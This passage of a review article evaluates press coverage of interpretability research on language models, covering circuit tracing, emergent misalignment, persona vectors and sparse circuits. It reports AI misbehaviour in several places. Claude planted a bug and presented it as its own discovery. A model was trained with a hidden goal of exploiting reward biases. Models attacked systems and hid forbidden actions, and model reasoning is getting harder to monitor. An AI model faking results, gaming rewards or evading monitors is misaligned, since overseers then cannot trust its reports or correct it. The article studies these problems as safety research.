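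He presents the result as a challenge to the assumption that language models always pick one word at a time. Claude still produces its text one token at a time, but the experiment contradicts the stronger claim that a model never prepares anything beyond the next token, which one clear counterexample is enough to refute.

### Why Claude makes things up

Heaven's last example is hallucination, in which a model confidently produces false information. He reports that the later stages of training seem to have made Claude refuse to speculate by default, and that it gives false answers when something else in the model overrides this default.

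Lindsey and colleagues found this by comparing two questions. They asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it had no record of such a person. Features for "can't answer" appear to be active by default in any conversation with a user. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for a familiar name suppressed them, and Claude answered "Basketball". The researchers could also induce a false answer by turning up the "known answer" features, which made Claude assign Batkin a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

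The paper examines one hallucination that arose without such interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one he did not write. The familiar-name features were weakly active and kept Claude from refusing, even though it could not name a paper he had written. When the team suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

Heaven writes that such errors seemed to happen most often with celebrities and other well-known subjects. The paper's only evidence for this is this one case, and it does not count how often such errors occur. Turning up the "unknown name" features did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work needed very high strengths. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their account explains well how a familiar name can lead to a false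 answer, but other hallucinations may have other causes.

### The limits of the method

The article describes the method's limits. Josh Batson of Anthropic told Heaven that the team was seeing maybe "a few percent" of what goes on inside Claude. Tracing even a very short prompt takes a person several hours, and the method can't show how training produced the structures it finds.

The papers report other limits that the article does not mention. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This success rate is separate from Batson's estimate of how much of the computation is visible at all. The published examples come from the successful quarter, and the researchers call them a biased sample.

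Without corrections, the stand-in chose the same next token as the original model in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues measured this on a small research model with 18 layers, using only tokens that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The result doesn't apply to Haiku, whose transcoder had an error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model's.

The method's biggest gap is that it doesn't explain attention. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later contains the word "Aunt" again. Claude predicts "Sally", and the graph shows only that it did so because "Sally" appeared earlier. The interesting step, finding the right earlier word, happens in the attention patterns, which the method copies and holds fixed. Ameisen and colleagues write that this makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation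 Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presented a way to add explanations of attention to the graphs.

Kahn covers the attention problem and explains that Anthropic had trained a separate network, so his *Fortune* article gives a better idea of the method than Heaven's does. Perrigo writes that researchers could see Claude's circuits "in perfect HD". This is wrong because the method works through an approximation, though he also reports that the method captures only a fraction of the computation. Of the three, only Heaven quotes researchers from outside Anthropic.

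Neither of those researchers challenged the method in the article, but later work did. The 2026 study *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* questions the units used to build the graphs, calling many transcoder features "neurons in disguise". If it is right, a transcoder may add imitation errors without making a model much easier to understand. Ameisen and colleagues had found the opposite in 2025, when their features outperformed strongly active neurons on every measure they used. Outsiders can't repeat that comparison on Haiku because Anthropic keeps the model's weights private.

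Researchers also disagree about what would count as success. Lindsey and colleagues argue that the best judge of a method is the discoveries it makes possible, as with a microscope. The 50% match measures how well a technique reconstructs a model, and Nanda, whose team had come to prefer practical tasks, called measures of that kind "pretty mediocre metrics".

The 2025 paper includes an experiment closer to a practical task. Other researchers had trained a model with a hidden goal, to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. One symptom was an unrequested rhyme about the task at the end of a poem. Lindsey and colleagues cut the probability of that rhyme from about 48% to 12% by suppressing features related to the biases. But they knew the hidden goal in advance, and they warned that finding no problem in a model this way would be only weak evidence that the model was safe.

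In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced free software that let outside researchers use the method to draw the graphs for open models. Neuronpedia, which hosts the graphs, published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and the startup Goodfire.

### "Biologists", and the Jacobian lens

In January 2026, the magazine named mechanistic interpretability a breakthrough technology of the year and ran an article titled *Meet the new biologists treating LLMs like aliens*. According to TechSpot's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*, the article describes researchers who study models as biologists or neuroscientists would, because even the models' developers no longer fully understand them. Anthropic had used the same comparison in the title of its 2025 paper. The comparison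 fits insofar as training produces mechanisms that nobody designed. But Lindsey and colleagues cautioned that the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy", whereas a cell is well defined.

Heaven returned to Anthropic's research in July 2026 with an article on a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system would change if each input changed slightly. An older tool, the logit lens, translates the activity in a model's middle layers into the words the model is likely to produce next. The new lens picks out words the model is likely to produce at some point soon, including some that never appear in the answer. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a string of letters that encodes a jellyfish protein and asked what it was, the lens showed "protein", "green" and the beginning of "fluorescent".

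The article describes a test in which Claude had to find a bug in a large body of code. When it failed, it decided to plant a bug and present it as a discovery. At that point the words "panic" and "fake" appeared repeatedly. Heaven calls this unnerving but adds that it is still a sophisticated form of word association. "Panic" may have appeared because it is the usual term for a fatal crash of an operating system's kernel, and Claude was planning to alter a kernel.

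Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare these word-like patterns to the small part of human brain activity that people can put into words and reason with. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds that Claude can report on these patterns when asked, but is less able to report on the rest of its processing. This might explain why Claude gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, if the steps of the sum lie outside the part it can report on, but that is only a guess.

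Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, praised the work but told Heaven that a thought could be present in the model without showing up in the lens. "For auditing, you probably want more of a guarantee," he said. Lindsey and colleagues had given much the same warning about circuit tracing fifteen months earlier.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. Circuit tracing was part of that programme. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies what it calls model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

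Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Lindsey emphasizes a growing need for interpretability. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If reading a model's text reveals less, researchers have more reason to inspect its activations directly. Claude and other models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wanted to know what had driven those decisions.

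In March 2025, Batson predicted to Kahn that within "another year or two" researchers would know more about how models think than about how people do. Twenty months later, his team was concerned that problems in a model's behaviour might become harder to catch.

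## The 2025 articles on OpenAI's transparent model and on model personas

Circuit tracing shows how a trained model reached one answer. Three other articles from 2025 are about training itself. Peter Hall and Grace Huckins wrote about how training on bad examples changes a model's general behaviour and how developers might prevent this. Heaven wrote about a model that OpenAI trained to be easy to understand.

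### Emergent misalignment and the "toxic persona"

Hall's *OpenAI can rehabilitate AI models that develop a "bad boy persona"* (June 2025) starts from a discovery made that February. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The team used the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after a model is trained on a narrow set of bad examples. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the rate of emergent misalignment at about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

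*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as teaching material. Since security holes did not cause the effect when the request gave an innocent reason for them, the model seems to have learned something about the intent behind the code.

Hall's article reports OpenAI's follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with "Rob a bank." Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice.

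The effect also appeared in o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, when the team rewarded it for wrong answers. Its reasoning sometimes took on a "bad boy persona", which gave Hall's article its title. A reward is a single number per answer, which is far too little information to teach a model what a villain is like. Wang and colleagues concluded that the training perhaps drew on something the model already represented.

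To look for it, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o. They then gave the original and the fine-tuned models the same 44 questions and computed, for every feature,

change = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

They ranked the features by this change, steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misbehaviour most strongly. The strongest, which ranked tenth, responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. The team named it the "toxic persona". Several of the other nine related to sarcasm.

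This suggests how narrow training could have broad effects. A model learns to imitate all sorts of characters from the text it is first trained on. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens whatever makes wrong answers more likely, including villainous characters, who behave badly in other ways besides writing bad code. Evans similarly thinks the model is most likely playing a role, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's notes on an interview with him.

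Adding the toxic-persona pattern to the original GPT-4o made it misbehave, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them behave better. Hall's claim that the researchers could stop the misalignment completely this way is too strong. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports almost complete success with the model trained on insecure code, but not with the one trained on bad legal advice.

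Hall's other figure is more accurate. He writes that around 100 good samples were enough to realign a model, and OpenAI gives 120, in 30 training steps of four examples each. The paper is inconsistent, giving 120 samples in one place, 200 in another and "a few hundred" in the abstract. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well as training on secure code, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, even though the original bad examples had all been code.

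"Rehabilitate" somewhat overstates the result. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

Hall is less reliable on the size of the models. He writes that the model in the February study had more than 30 billion parameters. That fits Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba that Betley's team also tested and that Nature Asia's summary of the work names alongside GPT-4o. But the study's main subject was GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published. Hall contrasts the 30 billion figure with models of around half a billion parameters in the work of Anna Soligo, a doctoral student at Imperial College London. Half a billion was the smallest size in one study from her group, while the study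 that isolated a direction for misalignment used a model with 14 billion.

The article's main caution came from Soligo, who told Hall that the misbehaviour was easy to study because the researchers had caused it themselves and knew what it looked like. Wang and colleagues make the same point about their own work. However, when they ranked the features using only the fine-tuning examples, without the test questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone would have had to recognise them in that list, though it is short enough to read through.

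Their best argument for inspecting a model's internals comes from mixing good and bad training examples. When 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic-persona feature was already clearly more active, but the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. A developer watching the feature would have had a warning that the test results did not provide. The model misbehaved only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

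Wang and colleagues called the study a "positive update" on sparse autoencoders, three months after Google DeepMind's team stopped prioritizing them. But Soligo's group found its misalignment direction without an autoencoder, by subtracting average activations. Adding that direction to a normal model caused up to 50% of its answers to be misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model corrected the misalignment. The autoencoder may therefore have been more useful for interpreting the direction than for finding it, though Wang's team reported faster progress with the autoencoder than with simpler methods.

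Both studies have since gone through peer review. *Nature* published the February study in 2026, and Wang and colleagues presented theirs at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Others have tested the claim that the bad character comes from the original training text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models, and steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of those features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant directions before any bad training, which makes it easier to argue that they cause the misbehaviour and don't just describe it afterwards.

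### Persona vectors

Huckins's *Forcing LLMs to be evil during training can make them nicer in the long run* (August 2025) is about preventing such a change. It reports on Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which deals mainly with three traits: "evil", sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination.

The method needs only a written description of a trait. A program uses the description to generate prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The persona vector is then

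v = average activation while showing the trait − average activation while showing its opposite

If two neurons average (3, 1) in evil answers and (1, 1) in harmless ones, subtracting the second pair from the first gives v = (2, 0). The second value is zero because that neuron is equally active in both. Adding v to a model's activations made it discuss unethical acts, flatter the user or make things up, depending on the trait v represented. The "evil" pattern also became active before an evil answer began, so a monitor could in principle detect the answer early.

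Subtracting the vector from a badly trained model reduced the trait but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Aaron Mueller of Boston University told Huckins that steering also takes extra computing power, which adds up when a company serves many users.

The researchers therefore tried the opposite, adding the vector during training and leaving it out afterwards. A simplified case with invented numbers makes this less paradoxical. Suppose that the bad examples are easiest to fit when the activation along v is 3. The model's own weights supply an amount w, which starts at 0, and the researchers add an amount s. Training reduces the error

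(w + s − 3)²

With no help (s = 0), training pushes w up to 3, and the model acquires the trait. With s = 3, the error is already zero, so w stays at 0. When the researchers remove s after training, the activation along v returns to 0. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. A real network has many other ways to fit its examples, so the argument makes the result plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

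The method worked well in the experiments. The team built data sets that normally produce the bad traits, including one of maths problems with wrong answers, and trained Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them. With the vector added, the models largely kept their good behaviour, with little or no loss on MMLU. The vector did not make them better than they were before this training, so "nicer" in Huckins's headline means nicer than the same model would have been after the same training without the vector.

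Checking data before training may be a more important use in practice. The researchers estimated how strongly each sample in a collection of a million real chatbot conversations would push a model towards a trait, then trained models on the samples with the highest and lowest estimates. The samples with high estimates produced more of the trait. Some were hard to spot by reading. Requests for romantic role-play, for instance, activated the sycophancy vector.

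Huckins describes the method accurately and warns that the models were much smaller than those behind popular chatbots. She writes that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic led the project, but Anthropic says participants in its Fellows programme led the research.

David Krueger of the University of Montreal told her that it can be appropriate to talk of personas, but that nobody knows whether they describe what happens inside a model. The experiments don't remove his doubt, because a direction can control how often a model flatters people even if the model has nothing like a whole character behind that behavior. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that bad training damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct and stable. Nobody has yet done the experiment that would distinguish this from a simple shift towards a villain.

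The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a later study that combined ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality scales used in psychology. Steering has also been tested on a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning this model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Steering it towards honesty, with a vector taken from the model before that fine-tuning, lowered the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. The vector therefore still worked after the fine-tuning, but it undid only about half of the increase. The steering was applied after training, so the result doesn't show whether the vaccine, which steers during training, works on a model of that size.

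### OpenAI's transparent model

Heaven's *OpenAI's new LLM exposes the secrets of how AI really works* (November 2025) draws on an exclusive preview of a study by Leo Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI. Interpretability researchers usually try to untangle an ordinary, "dense" model, in which each neuron connects to thousands of others. Gao's team instead trained a model with few connections, which they call a weight-sparse transformer.

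OpenAI's transparent model resembles GPT-2, except that nearly all of its weights are zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest versions. After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each table and sets the rest to zero. The model has to learn its task with the few connections that remain, which end up being a few dozen per neuron at most.

The researchers then choose a simple task and prune the model, using a second round of optimisation to search for the smallest set of parts that can still do the task. They freeze every other part at its average value. The remaining parts are the nodes of a circuit, and the nonzero weights between them are its edges.

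Heaven's example is closing a quotation mark. In the programming language Python, a string that opens with a single quote has to close with a single quote, and one that opens with a double quote has to close with a double. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works as follows, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025):

1. The opening quote activates one channel if it is single and another if it is double.
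2. Two neurons in the first layer turn this into two signals: "there is a quote here" and "which type it is".
3. Ten layers later, an attention operation uses the first signal to find the quote, skipping the words in between, and copies the second signal to the end of the string.
4. The model predicts the matching quote.

The type signal might be +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote. For the unfinished string 'hello, the attention operation would then look back to the opening quote and copy its −1, so the model would close the string with a single quote. Gao told Heaven that this is exactly the procedure a person would write by hand, though the model had learned it by itself.

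The researchers tested the circuit by removing parts of the model. The circuit still did the task when they removed everything else, and the model failed when they removed only the circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on average across its tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict text about equally well. The results were less clear for harder tasks, and the team can only partly explain the circuit that tracks the type of a variable in a program.

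Heaven's headline considerably overstates the findings in his article, which concern a very small model doing very simple things. Gao estimated, without having tested it directly, that the model is at most as capable as GPT-1, from 2018. Elisenda Grigsby, a mathematician at Boston College, praised the methods but doubted that they would scale to bigger models with more varied and difficult tasks. Heaven reports that the researchers accepted this as a serious limitation.

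The team's own figures support Grigsby. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the post announcing the work, describes the models as extremely expensive to train and run, and the method as unlikely ever to produce a leading model directly. Keeping the circuits readable was difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Gao told Heaven that a fully interpretable model on the level of GPT-3 might be possible within a few years. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and although a sparse model wouldn't need that many, the gap is still large. In a comment on Gao's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would handle the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons.

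One way around this drawback is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. The team trained the two together with "bridges", which translate the activations of one into those of the other, so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicts text well. If this works for large models, the headline will seem much more justified, but the results so far are preliminary.

Heaven makes two small mistakes. He dates GPT-3 to 2021, but OpenAI introduced it in 2020. He also uses "superposition" for a neuron that responds to several concepts. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and superposition is a hypothesis about why these neurons exist. A year later, the magazine covered a dispute that centered on this difference.

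Gao and colleagues presented the study at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, and other researchers have built on it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a large share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of the dense models it examines.

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a more critical study from Anthropic's Fellows programme, reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match what the full model computes. This could happen because pruning searches for any small set of parts that does the task, and that set might do it differently once everything else is frozen. OpenAI's removal test shows that the full model needs those parts, but not that it uses them in the same way. Until someone settles this, it is safest to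 read the quotation-mark circuit as one procedure that the model's parts can carry out.

### Cammarata and "already clean" networks

OpenAI built its sparse model on the assumption that neurons in ordinary networks have too many unrelated functions to be understood. In October 2026 the magazine covered a challenge to that assumption in *"We were looking at it wrong": The explosive claim that's upended the AI world*. The challenge came from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had earlier worked on OpenAI's attempt to explain every neuron in GPT-2.

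In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata re-examines the evidence that had persuaded him and the rest of the field that networks are tangled. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model with a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. According to the magazine's account, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), he now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share.

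He also retrained the network with newer design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but he counts 99–100% of those in the retrained version as easy to interpret. He then varied the network's size 300-fold. If superposition were the right explanation, a smaller network should pack more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is his best evidence because it tests a case where the two explanations predict different results, though it only covers image models.

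In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neurons have one main job (counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately), about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In its 2023 project, OpenAI found only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable. The difference is due partly to better tools and partly to how a single job is defined. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as one idea branching out, while a stricter judge might count several. He says the percentages depend on such choices.

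Reactions in the magazine's article ranged from praise of the essay as the AI paper of the year to dismissal. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it greatly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) presented his disagreement with Cammarata as a split in the field.

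Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because knowing what activates each neuron is far from knowing how millions of them together produce an answer. Cammarata regards the role of combinations as an open question. If he is right about single neurons, researchers could often study a model directly, without first building an autoencoder or a sparse copy. He and his colleagues have promised a technical paper on modern language models, which should let others check the audit.
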